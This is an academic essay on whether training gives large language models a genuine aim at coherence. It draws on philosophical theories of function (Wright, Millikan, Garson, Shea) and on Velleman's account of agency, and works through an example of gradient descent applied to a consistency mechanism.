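# Does training give an AI a real aim at coherence, or only the appearance of one?

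## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that write code or carry out tasks on a computer. The text they write is mostly coherent, in that conclusions follow from premises and the end of a long answer usually agrees with its beginning. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where this coherence comes from. Some think training has made coherence a function of these systems, and perhaps something they aim at. Others think the models reproduce the coherence of the people whose writing they learned from and have no such aim of their own.

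Suppose a user gives a model a company's accounts and asks for a summary. In the first paragraph, the model writes that costs rose in every quarter. In the fourth, it writes that costs fell in the spring. It then writes "That conflicts with what I wrote above", goes back to the figures and corrects the opening claim. A person who did the same would have been trying to give a consistent account. The question is whether the model was trying to do so too.

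One answer, based on the model's history, is yes, or close to yes. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical weights in whatever direction improves its score. If mechanisms that catch contradictions improved the score, they exist because of what they do, much as hearts exist because they pump blood. Philosophers use the term "selected function" for an effect that explains, through a history of selection or learning, why the thing that produces it exists or persists. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that leading theories of mental representation already rely on such functions, and that learning could supply them in an artificial network. The repair in the accounts summary would then be a mechanism performing its function. An aim, however, is an end that belongs to a whole system and sets a standard of success for what it does. A heart has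 a function but no aim, so this answer still needs a step from function to aim.

The rival answer is that the aim at coherence belongs to the people who wrote the training text, and the model shows only the outward signs of it. People usually try to be consistent when they write, and they sometimes correct their own slips on the page. A system that predicts such text well will produce consistency, and even self-correction, because that is how such text tends to continue. A recording of a careful lecturer is also consistent, although the recorder has no aim at consistency. A language model, unlike a recorder, composes new sentences, but on this view that doesn't give it an aim of its own.

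The training objective alone does not settle whether a model has a real aim at coherence. Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing except predict tokens. The inference ignores later training, which optimises the model for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Their point rules out a quick argument against aims without showing that a model has any. A defender of the imitation view can accept it, since a model that only imitates may have complex internal processes and still have no aim of its own.

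### Why philosophers care

Whether a model has a real aim at coherence may matter for more than the quality of its prose. Since the 1980s, the philosopher J. David Velleman has developed a theory of agency in which, as Ward (2019) summarises it in *Moving Stories*, an agent is a system with a drive to act in ways that make sense to itself. If Velleman is right, asking whether a model has such an aim is part of asking whether it is an agent at all.

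Velleman's claim is about a constitutive aim, one that something must have in order to be the kind of thing it is. *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (Katsafanas 2018) says that an aim is constitutive of an activity if every instance of the activity has the aim, and having it is part of what makes something an instance of that activity. In the standard example, a person who moves chess pieces legally but doesn't try for checkmate, or even a draw, is not playing chess. Over a few moves, it may be impossible to tell this person from someone who is playing. Much of the difficulty with language models is likewise in telling from behavior whether an aim is present.

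The argument that action itself has such an aim begins with an observation from Elizabeth Anscombe. People who do something intentionally know what they are doing without having to watch themselves. Velleman's explanation is that agents want to know what they are doing, and satisfy this want by forming an expectation of what they will do and then acting as they expected. Katsafanas gives the example of someone who would like a cup of coffee. Walking to the kitchen and pouring a cup makes sense to that person; pouring the pot down the sink would not, so the want to understand favours the cup. If every intentional action has this want among its causes, and would not be an action without it, then action constitutively aims at self-understanding, which Velleman sometimes calls intelligibility. (The aim can operate below the level of conscious intention.)

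The weak point in Velleman's argument is that his account of Anscombe's observation must be the best explanation available, and other philosophers start elsewhere. Christine Korsgaard starts from the idea that an action must belong to the agent as a unified whole, and concludes that Kant's categorical imperative is the principle that constitutes action. According to a well-known objection, a constitutive aim also has no authority over someone who sees no reason to be an agent in the first place. That objection concerns whether the aim can give anyone reasons, which is separate from the question that bears on language models, whether a given system has the aim.

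Ward recounts a thought experiment that applies the theory to a robot. Daniel Dennett imagined Gilbert, a robot that produces a running commentary on its own activities. In Dennett's view, the commentary describes a unified self where there is only a patchwork of subsystems, and it has no effect on what Gilbert does. Velleman replied that the commentary could also guide Gilbert's behavior. Suppose Gilbert announces that it will fetch batteries from the supply closet, and the stored announcement later causes it to run a routine for going to the closet instead of one for saving energy. Gilbert then acts to fit its own story, and for Velleman that makes it a real agent. Two robots could therefore produce equally coherent commentaries while only one is an agent.

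A coding agent that writes "I will run the tests first" and then runs them looks like the steering Gilbert. The written plan stays in the model's input and affects everything that comes after it. But people who announce a plan in ordinary documents also tend to carry it out, so a good predictor would continue the same way. The plan influences the behaviour either way, but it is an open question whether it does so through anything like a drive to make sense to oneself.

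Velleman's standard for agency is also stricter than some others. Patrick Butlin, in work that Millière and Buckner discuss, counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably meet that standard. A model could be an agent in Butlin's sense but lack the aim that Velleman thinks essential.

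### Three kinds of coherence

The word "coherence" covers several properties, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A passage has *textual coherence* when its sentences fit together and do not contradict one another. The accounts summary was not coherent in this sense until the model corrected it.

*Consistency across assertions* is agreement among the things a model asserts on different occasions, in different wordings and to different users. A model asked to continue an astronomer's lecture and then a flat-earther's pamphlet may produce two passages that are each coherent but contradict each other throughout. Philosophers who ask whether models have beliefs care about this property. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, whose criteria Millière and Buckner report, require a belief-like state to be accurate, logically and semantically consistent with other such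 states, readable by the same method across topics, and used by the model in producing its output.

Velleman's notion of *self-intelligibility* means acting in ways that make sense to oneself, which requires some view of oneself for the actions to fit. It can conflict with strict consistency. Ward describes how Velleman came to distinguish making sense of oneself through causes and motives from making sense of oneself through stories. For example, a doctoral student may continue a thesis that is no longer worth the effort because dropping it would leave those years without a resolution. Continuing looks like a mistake when effort is weighed against benefit, but it makes sense as part of a life story.

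Evidence for textual coherence is therefore not yet evidence for self-intelligibility. An encyclopedia is coherent but does not act, and a model might give consistent answers about chemistry in a thousand separate conversations without having any view of itself that its behaviour could fit. To show that a model has Velleman's aim, one would need evidence that it has some picture of what it is and what it is doing, and that this picture helps determine what it does next.

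### How a language model is made

The two answers disagree about what training does, so comparing them requires some technical detail. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the model selects a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

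In pre-training, developers show the network an enormous body of existing text and score its predictions with the cross-entropy loss. For each position in the text the loss is

loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when a model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. The formula has no term for coherence, so coherence can lower the loss only where it helps the model predict what a writer wrote.

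Gradient descent uses the score, or loss *L*, to adjust the network's weights. For each weight *w*, the training program calculates how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a vast quantity of text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), for example, describes a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the resulting loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text.

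The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then moves on to a governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. This is a poor answer, but a cluttered web page might continue this way. A post-trained model, Tülu 3, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

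Post-training accounts for the difference. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers apply the same next-token loss to examples of prompts with good responses. The model still learns to reproduce text that someone else supplied. Preference training then introduces judgements of the model's own output. In the classic version, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. When a program can check the result, as with mathematics or code, developers can use that check as the reward instead, which Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

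*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) notes that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning approximate a fixed, external dataset, while reinforcement learning works on what the model itself generates. This difference matters for the imitation argument because a mimic, in the strict sense, is a system trained to copy an agent's outputs without feedback on what those outputs achieve. A model that has had only pre-training and fine-tuning fits that description fairly well, but reinforcement learning also shapes the model through feedback on results. Preference training also scores a response as a whole, so an inconsistency between the first and fourth paragraphs can lower the score even if each token was likely in its context.

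### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

Until recently, the feedback stages were small compared with pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of scaling up pre-training to 2018–2023, when OpenAI increased the amount of pre-training a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. As late as December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train, of which post-training took only 5,000, or less than 0.2%. The reinforcement learning that turned the same base model into DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the pre-training figure by Lambert's estimate.

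Post-training once used less compute than pre-training, but for some models it now uses more. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training this coding model used more compute than pre-training its base model. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) judges that on balance reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pre-training. Lambert's example is Beam, which was pre-trained for under four weeks on 6,144 chips and then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, so reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

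The compute used in a training stage is only a rough guide to how much that stage shapes the model, though. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, and a pass-or-fail grade on a long attempt gives at most one bit of information, whereas pre-training supplies the right answer at every token. The stages also overlap more than they do in the textbook sequence. Developers now mix worked reasoning into the training text before reinforcement learning starts, and Lambert doubts whether a "true base model", with hardly any ability to reason step by step, still exists.

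Researchers also disagree about what post-training adds. On the elicitation view, it mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has. If that holds for self-correction, the ability to make the repair in the accounts summary came from human writers after all. Lambert has found the view useful but expects it to hold only where post-training is light, which is no longer true of the leading models.

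The clearest published case of self-repair under reinforcement learning is R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded DeepSeek R1. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded correct answers and a required format that put the reasoning between markers. During training the model began to reflect on its work and try alternative approaches. DeepSeek had not rewarded reflection itself. Reflection presumably spread because attempts that included it reached the right answer more often, which is the kind of history that the selected-function view needs. But the base model had already trained on trillions of tokens, and people often change their minds in writing, so reinforcement may have amplified a habit that began as imitation. R1-Zero's reasoning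 was also hard to read and switched between languages, so rewarding right answers had encouraged the model to check its work without making its text coherent.

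## How a history of selection gives something a function

If we say that R1-Zero reflects because reflection produced right answers, we are explaining a thing by its effects. Biologists often do this, as when they say that zebras have stripes because stripes keep biting flies away. In *Functions and Populations*, the philosopher Justin Garson points out how odd this is. A zebra must have stripes before they can keep flies away, so the effect seems to come too late to explain its cause. The explanation works because stripes had this effect on earlier zebras. Those with stripes suffered less from flies and left more offspring than those without, which is part of why zebras have stripes today.

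Deterring flies is therefore a selected function of the stripes. The first attempt at an exact definition of selected function also covered things that plainly have no function, and philosophers still disagree about how to exclude them.

### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

Larry Wright made that attempt in 1973. Wright's analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, has two conditions. X has the function Z if and only if

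1. Z is a result of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Blood circulates because the heart is there, and animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood, so pumping blood meets both conditions. Hearts also make a noise, but that isn't why animals have them, so the noise fails the second condition and is only a side effect.

Wright's formula was far shorter than its predecessors, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, traces this to a change in what philosophers expected of an explanation. Carl Hempel and others had wanted functional explanations to work like deductions, so that the function of the heart would imply that hearts exist. Such deductions fail because something other than a heart might have moved the blood. Wright required only that a function help explain why the thing is there. Other analyses had defined a function as a contribution to some goal, but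 Wright objected that a contribution made by luck is not a function.

In 1976, Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula that Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, calls devastating. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas. Any scientist who tries to seal it breathes the gas and passes out. Knocking out scientists is a result of the leak, and the leak is still there because it knocks them out. Both of Wright's conditions hold, yet nobody would call this the leak's function. Boorse also gave more realistic cases, such as obesity, which makes people less active and so keeps them obese, but does not have the function of keeping them inactive. Godfrey-Smith adapts the objection to a small rock that holds up a larger one in a fast stream. The current would carry the small rock off if the larger one did not pin it there, so it stays because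 it holds up the larger rock.

Wright eventually conceded a similar case, in which a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. He added the requirement that the effect be a "virtue" of some kind. This would rule out the hose, since a leak does a hose no good. But then we must know what is good for a thing before we can say what its function is, and Garson objects that this brings values into a theory meant to do without them.

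The formula is also defective because its first condition requires X to do Z, so a heart too damaged to pump would have no function. It is more natural to say that the heart has a function but fails to perform it.

### The repair by selection

In the 1980s Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan separately found the same remedy, which was to require a process of selection. Neander's theory is called "selected effects", and Millikan's term is "proper function". In 1991 Neander defined an organ's function as what earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

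Millikan's theory covers more than organs. Anything can have a proper function directly if it belongs to a family whose members are copied from earlier members, and if there was selection among them. As Roloff explains, these two requirements exclude cycles. Evaporation leads to rain, and rain supplies the water for more evaporation, but the water cycle is not copied and is not selected over alternatives. The phrase "Pass the salt" is copied, and it can have the proper function of getting people to pass the salt because speakers keep repeating it for that result.

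The requirement of past selection excludes Boorse's cases. The leak does not descend from earlier leaks that, by knocking out scientists, left more copies of themselves than harmless leaks did. The small rock has no ancestors. Obesity may well run in families, but, as Neander argued, selection did not favour it for making people sedentary.

The repair also gives a clear account of malfunction. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, because all three depend on history, whereas being able to perform the function depends on present condition. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands spread by doing so. Philosophers call functions "normative" for this reason, but most of them mean only that something with a function can fail to perform it, not that anyone ought to do anything about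 the failure.

A trait can also lose its function. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs were for flying, but a penguin's flipper doesn't malfunction when the penguin stays on the ground. Godfrey-Smith therefore counts only recent selection, so a trait's function is whatever effect has recently kept it in the population, even if the trait first appeared for some other reason. On this view, R1-Zero's habit of reflection could in principle acquire a function even if it began as imitation, provided that feedback later preserved it because of its results.

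### Functions without history

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins rejected the assumption that the point of naming a function is to explain why something is there. His analysis takes something a whole system can do and breaks it down into the simpler things its parts do. The circulatory system moves material around the body partly through the heart's pumping, so pumping is the heart's function. This is a role function. It depends on how the system works now, so a heart that came into existence yesterday could have it.

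Role functions, at least on their own, provide no standard by which a part can fail. If a part's role is something it is able to do, then a part that loses the ability loses the role. In Garson's example, a crushed kneecap no longer allows the knee to extend, and in this thin sense of "function" it has simply changed what it does. Role functions are also hard to distinguish from side effects. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, object that neurons give off heat as well as signals, and that a causal-role analysis gives no reason to count the signals, rather than the heat, as the function.

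Some of Cummins's followers accept that his account has no notion of malfunction and hold that biology can do without one. Others define malfunction by comparing a part with others of its type. Godfrey-Smith thinks a part malfunctions, in Cummins's framework, if it can't do what other parts of its type do to give the larger system its abilities. This is a real standard, but unlike the selected-function standard, it depends on which system and ability one has chosen to explain, and it needs other parts of the type that still work.

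Godfrey-Smith recommends keeping both notions of function, but separate, because they are used to answer different questions. A neuroscientist who says that the sheath around a nerve fibre is for fast signalling might be explaining why animals have such sheaths, or how the brain manages a difficult task. The statement can be true in both senses, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Similarly, someone who finds a component in a language model that flags contradictions has found a role function, but would need to know about the training history to call it a selected function.

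### Selection for and selection of

Even when we know the history, we have to say which effect selection favoured, because traits come bundled together. Hearts that pumped well also thumped, so selection produced many thumping hearts. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober used a child's toy to separate the favoured effect from the one that came with it. The toy is a closed tube with several horizontal shelves inside, each with smaller holes than the one above. Balls of different sizes start at the top. When a child shakes the tube, the balls fall until they reach holes too small for them, and only the smallest get to the bottom.

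In this toy, all the balls of one size have the same colour, and the smallest balls are green. After enough shaking, the balls at the bottom are all small and green. Sober says there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small ones, because size determines which balls fall through. Small balls painted red would still reach the bottom, and a large green ball would get stuck near the top.

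The selected functions of a trait are the effects it was selected for. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls are green, the balls that pass are selected for their size, and their greenness just comes along with it. The heart's noise likewise comes along with its pumping, so making noise isn't one of the heart's selected functions. A gene that spreads only because it sits beside a useful gene on the same chromosome doesn't gain a function by spreading, since it wasn't selected for any effect of its own.

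A benefit can also arise without selection for it. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Fruit flies that develop in the heat grow up smaller, apparently as an unavoidable result of their metabolism, and small flies dry out more easily. For one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are also the humid ones, so the flies grow larger where the air is dry, which helps them survive. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same metabolism puts the flies at a disadvantage. In Godfrey-Smith's view, adjusting size to moisture isn't a function of the metabolism even in the Middle Eastern flies, because they would have had that metabolism whether or not it helped them.

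The distinction is often harder to apply than it is in the toy, where repainting a ball changes its color without changing its other properties. When two properties have gone together throughout a history of selection and both helped, there may be no single answer to what would have happened without one of them. The best-known example involves a frog.

### What the frog's eye represents

The frog matters because many philosophers use selected functions to explain how a brain state can be about something. Their theories, known as teleosemantics, start from the fact that such a state can be mistaken. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street may take it for a cat. If the person's mental state has a function that involves cats, the paper can set it off wrongly. A cruder theory, on which a mental state represents whatever caused it, can't count this as a mistake, because the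 paper would be part of what the state represents.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they respond by running into trees, looking up or looking down. For Papineau, the response of the monkeys that hear a call fixes its meaning. Looking up is appropriate when there is an eagle overhead, so the call that prompts it means "eagle", even if passing clouds and aeroplanes set it off more often than eagles do. A false alarm only makes a monkey glance up, whereas a missed eagle can kill it, so the call may be worth having even if it is usually wrong. All of the call's benefits come from the times when there is an eagle.

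In the general scheme, a state R causes a behaviour B, and the system that uses R has the function of achieving some end E. R then represents the condition C under which B will achieve E. The system that produces R and the system that uses it can both be inside one animal. For instance, a visual system can produce R and a system that controls movement can use it.

A frog catches flies by flicking its tongue at small dark things that move across its field of view. Cells in its visual system respond to such things and trigger the snap. The frog snaps just as readily at a small pellet that an experimenter sends past it. People usually say that the frog's state represents a fly and that the frog mistakes the pellet for one. But the state might instead represent food, or just a small dark moving thing. In that last case, the frog sees the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food.

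Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't determine whether a frog's target is flies, food, or small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, most small dark moving things were flies, and the flies were food. A frog that snapped at things fitting one description therefore also snapped at things fitting the others, and it survived equally well whichever description we use.

Sober's distinction helps rule out flies. The frog gained nothing in particular from eating a fly rather than some other nourishing insect, so there was presumably no selection for detecting flies as such. That leaves food and small dark things, and both properties mattered. The frog's eye responded to darkness and movement, and this response got the frog food that nourished it.

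Theorists disagree about which part of that chain determines what the state represents. Millikan looks to the systems that use the state. A snap helps the digestive system only if it brings in something edible, so on her view the state represents frog food. Papineau's scheme gives the same result if the end E is getting nourishment. Neander looks to the system that produces the state. That system's job is to respond to a certain visible pattern, and scientists who study the frog's vision would find nothing wrong with a frog that snaps at a pellet. Neander therefore held that the state represents something small, dark and moving.

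Fred Dretske found the same difficulty in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, and therefore down into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. A bacterium led this way has made a mistake if its magnets are there to indicate a lack of oxygen, but not if they are there to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske couldn't find a fact that settled which function the magnets have, and for a time he suggested that only creatures that can learn new ways of detecting something can determinately represent it.

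These philosophers all accept that the frog's visual cells have a function but disagree about how to describe it, and complete knowledge of the frog's ancestry would not settle the disagreement. Similarly, a complete record of a model's training might not settle whether a mechanism is for coherence or for something that usually accompanies it.

### Learning, and things that last

Natural selection is slow, and people represent things that their remote ancestors never met, such as democracy. Teleosemantics therefore needs functions that can arise within one lifetime. Dretske proposed that an inner state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives it a role in controlling behaviour because it indicates that thing. As Godfrey-Smith notes, this proposal fits Wright's original formula. It doesn't fit Millikan's repair, because a state that one animal acquires by learning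 is hardly one of a line of copies.

Millikan avoids this problem by letting functions pass from a mechanism to its products. If evolution gave the brain a mechanism whose proper function is to produce useful connections, a connection that the mechanism makes in the right way has a "derived" proper function, even if no connection like it existed before.

Garson would drop the requirement of copying. On the generalised selected effects theory, a trait's function is the activity that made it spread faster than its rivals in a population or outlast them. Neurons in the hippocampus do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them new functions. The same holds for trial and error. An infant may find that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a softer one. If the infant comes to use the piercing cry instead of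 the softer one for that reason, bringing the father becomes its function. Garson's main argument is that the reason to accept the original theory was that it explained both why a trait is there and how it can fail, and a history of outlasting rivals explains these just as well.

A history of learning can also give a trait a function that conflicts with its inherited one. For example, evolution may have shaped the brain's reward system to pursue food and sex, and an addiction may then give it the function of pursuing cocaine. Garson considers such conflicts an interesting consequence of the theory, not a problem for it.

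The obvious danger is that Boorse's counterexamples will come back. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson's first answer was that rocks on a beach are not a population, since the wearing away of one has no effect on the others. Neander pointed out that rocks in a heap grind against each other in the waves. Garson added that in a real population each member affects many others, and critics replied with rockslides and rock tumblers. In the current version, the members of a population must affect each other's prospects through their use of some shared resource. Animals at a waterhole do this and tumbling rocks do not. (Whether the weights that gradient descent adjusts do anything similar is a question for the theory of training.)

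Three repairs in a row may look like special pleading, but the stricter theory, which requires copying, also has trouble excluding things without functions. Clay crystals can grow, split and pass on their structure in something like natural selection. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Both cases involve copying, but neither seems to involve functions. Requiring copying is therefore not enough to exclude things like rocks, and Garson has a fair case that learning should count as a source of functions.

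Nicholas Shea's account in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is similarly broad but starts from outcomes that a system produces robustly, from a range of starting points and in varied circumstances. Such an outcome becomes a function when its past consequences help explain why the system produces it. Shea describes three ways this can happen. One is natural selection. Another is the persistence of the individual, as when an animal's way of getting food keeps the animal alive and so preserves its disposition to get food that way. The third is learning from feedback, in which an outcome leads to a reward that strengthens whatever produced the outcome.

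Persistence is the most doubtful of the three, because the leaking hose also persists through its own effects. Garson uses panic disorder to make the same objection to other theories that rely on persistence. A person feels light-headed in a yoga posture, takes it for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards the person watches for odd sensations, which makes new attacks more likely, and avoids the posture, which removes the chance to learn that it was harmless. The disorder sustains itself in several ways, but the attacks don't have the function of making people watchful. Shea's theory partly avoids this objection because it requires an effect to help the whole organism survive, and panic attacks usually don't. A language model has no body to keep alive, so learning from feedback is the item on Shea's list that applies to it most directly.

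### Whether functions need selection at all

In 2024 Hanzhe Dong and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that all these theories give history the wrong role. On their goal-contribution account, a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. If a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar, they think the trait clearly has a function from the start, before selection has had time to act. They say the same of a newly invented gadget. Philosophers have long made the point with stranger cases, such as Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that comes about by chance and has no history.

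In *Selection is Inescapable (Part 1)*, Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi argue that most new traits are small changes to old ones, whose functions they inherit. When a patch of light-sensitive cells first folded inward, it began to register the direction of light as well as its presence. Sensing direction was at first an accidental benefit, and it became a function once selection had favoured the fold for it. They see no reason to think that a wholly new ability, if one did appear, would be *supposed* to do anything. They say a gadget gets its function either from being selected by designers and buyers or from its designer's intentions.

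Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi's *Selection is Inescapable (Part 2)* argues against the goal-contribution account of function, using an epidemic as its main case. If pneumonia stopped nearly all lungs from working, lungs would no longer contribute regularly to survival, so on this account they would have no function and there would be nothing wrong with them. Regularity also seems the wrong test of function. At most one sperm in 300 million fertilises an egg, yet sperm are for fertilising eggs. Doctors often save lives by listening to heart sounds, yet hearts are not for making sounds.

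Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, reply that one should look at what a trait does when it does contribute. Sperm seldom contribute anything, but when they do, it is almost always by fertilising an egg. Lungs keep their function in an epidemic because, if they did contribute to survival, they would do it by supplying oxygen. Dong and Piccinini suggest that an effect is regular enough to be a function if natural selection could act on it. They accept that this criterion mentions selection, but they reverse the usual order, insisting that selection can favour an effect because the effect is already a function.

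Hundertmark identified a problem with this reply in a comment. If a trait's function is whatever it *would* contribute, then a womb might have the function of releasing eggs, since doing so would help an organism reproduce. To rule this out, the account must require that some wombs actually release eggs, but then the epidemic becomes a problem again. Defining function by a history of selection avoids both problems, because that history consists of what earlier traits did, and a present epidemic can't change it.

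Piccinini's *Function Drives Structural Development* has since offered a different kind of evidence, using the example of a skin graft. Cells in the graft and the surrounding tissue exchange chemical signals, join up their blood vessels and grow new ones until blood flows through the graft. These abilities presumably evolved for ordinary growth, long before surgery existed, but they work just as well in a graft. A defender of selected functions could answer that the cells' function was always to bring blood to tissue that lacks it, and that a graft is one more place to do so. How well this answer works depends on how broadly one may describe a function, which was also the problem in the frog example.

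The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Dong and Piccinini allow a stronger notion of function, which they equate with adaptation and which requires that selection favoured the effect. Hundertmark and colleagues allow a looser one, on which a part's function is whatever it would contribute to a fully working system in its natural environment. Past selection determines what counts as working and as natural. The two sides now disagree mostly about which notion comes first.

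For language models, the choice between the two accounts matters because the goal-contribution account can assign a function only where there is a goal. An organism's goals are survival and reproduction. For artifacts, the relevant goals are those of the users, according to Dong and Piccinini. On that basis, the repair in the accounts summary has a function because somebody wanted a reliable summary. This is a deployment function, something that the people who design, deploy or use a system have it do. A model could have any number of deployment functions without having an aim of its own. A selected function depends on the details of what training rewarded and preserved, not on anyone's present wishes.

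## Whether gradient descent is selection of the right kind

Developers start training a language model from a single network with random weights, which has no ancestors or offspring. If selected functions require something like natural selection, training may not be similar enough to give any part of the network a function.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that gradient descent is similar enough to natural selection. They describe training as a kind of artificial selection that acts on a model's weights. Arrangements of weights tend to persist when they reduce prediction error, just as biological traits tend to persist when they improve fitness, so the function of an arrangement is its part in reducing that error. They want to show that a network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text, could represent things by the standards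 of teleosemantics. The argument would apply equally well to a mechanism that keeps a text consistent.

Butlin (2022) compares natural selection and learning in more detail in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, and picks out five elements they share. The right-hand column of the table below applies these elements to the pre-training of a language model.

| Element | Natural selection | Pre-training |
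|---|---|---|
| An entity with features that can persist or change | A population and its traits | A network and its weights |
| An environment | The habitat | The training text and the program that scores predictions |
| Inputs | The conditions each generation meets | The tokens before the one to predict |
| Outputs | What organisms do because of their traits | A probability for each possible next token |
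| Feedback | Numbers of offspring | The loss and the adjustments that follow from it |

Outputs fit Butlin's scheme least well. In the scheme they affect the environment, but in pre-training a prediction affects only the score, and the next word of the training text is the same whatever the network predicted. Butlin evidently thinks this is enough for a function, though. One of the paper's main examples is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose answers had no influence on which picture came next, and Butlin says it performs the function of classifying images.

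Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect and that some things, like the leaking hose, persist because of their effects without having functions. But unlike a leak, learning can build up complex abilities bit by bit, as natural selection does. Mechanisms of learning also have functions, since they come either from natural selection or from designers. Butlin takes this as a further reason to think that what these mechanisms produce can meet or fall short of a standard.

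### One update, worked through

Suppose a model is writing the accounts summary and the next word must be either "rose" or "fell". The text has already said that costs rose in every quarter, so "rose" is the consistent continuation. One component of the network becomes active when there is an earlier claim on the same subject, and it adds an amount *w* to the log-odds of the consistent word. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so even odds give zero.) If nothing else favours either word, then

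*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*))

loss = −log *p*, when the next word is "rose"

At the start *w* is 0, so *p* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The training text continues with "rose". The gradient, which measures how the loss changes as *w* changes, is *p* − 1, or −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is

*w* = 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05

This raises *p* to about 0.512 and lowers the loss to about 0.668. If the same situation comes up again and the text again continues with "rose", *w* goes to about 0.099 and the loss falls to about 0.645.

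Writers sometimes contradict themselves, and when the text continues with "fell", the update pushes *w* down. Suppose writers are consistent four times in five. The average gradient is *p* − 0.8, so *w* tends to rise until *p* reaches 0.8, which happens when *w* is about 1.39. After that, *w* only fluctuates around that value. If something cut *w* to 0.5, *p* would drop to about 0.62, and later updates would tend to restore it.

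The network has a component with a weight *w* near 1.39 partly because adding to the log-odds of the consistent word lowered the loss. If the component had added to the log-odds of the inconsistent word instead, the same updates would have made *w* negative. In this sense the component's effect explains why it persists, so Wright's formula, that a thing is there because of what it does, seems to hold.

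The component's influence on predictions cannot explain the first update, because *w* was zero and the component had no influence yet. That update depended on what a slightly larger *w* would have done. From the second update on, the component influences predictions, and *w* keeps its value because of that influence. Similarly, a mutation does not first appear because of its later benefits.

Butlin finds the same pattern in AlexNet. Certain activations correlate with pictures of pandas, and training tends to preserve the weights through which those activations lead to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. This satisfies Dretske's requirement that learning give an inner state its role because of what the state indicates. The simple word example leaves out a lot, since a real network would spread such a mechanism over many weights. The word it calls "consistent" is also the likelier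 one, and whether training selects for consistency or likelihood is a separate problem.

### One network and no rivals

Striped zebras competed with unstriped ones, but pre-training usually involves only one network. There was no second network with *w* at −0.05 that made worse predictions and was eliminated.

A selected function depends on what things actually did, so picking one network from all those that training might have produced is not the right kind of selection. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an architecture as defining a set of networks with the same structure but different weights, from which learning selects one. This is selection only in the sense in which someone selects a number between one and ten, because nearly all the networks in the set never exist and so never do anything.

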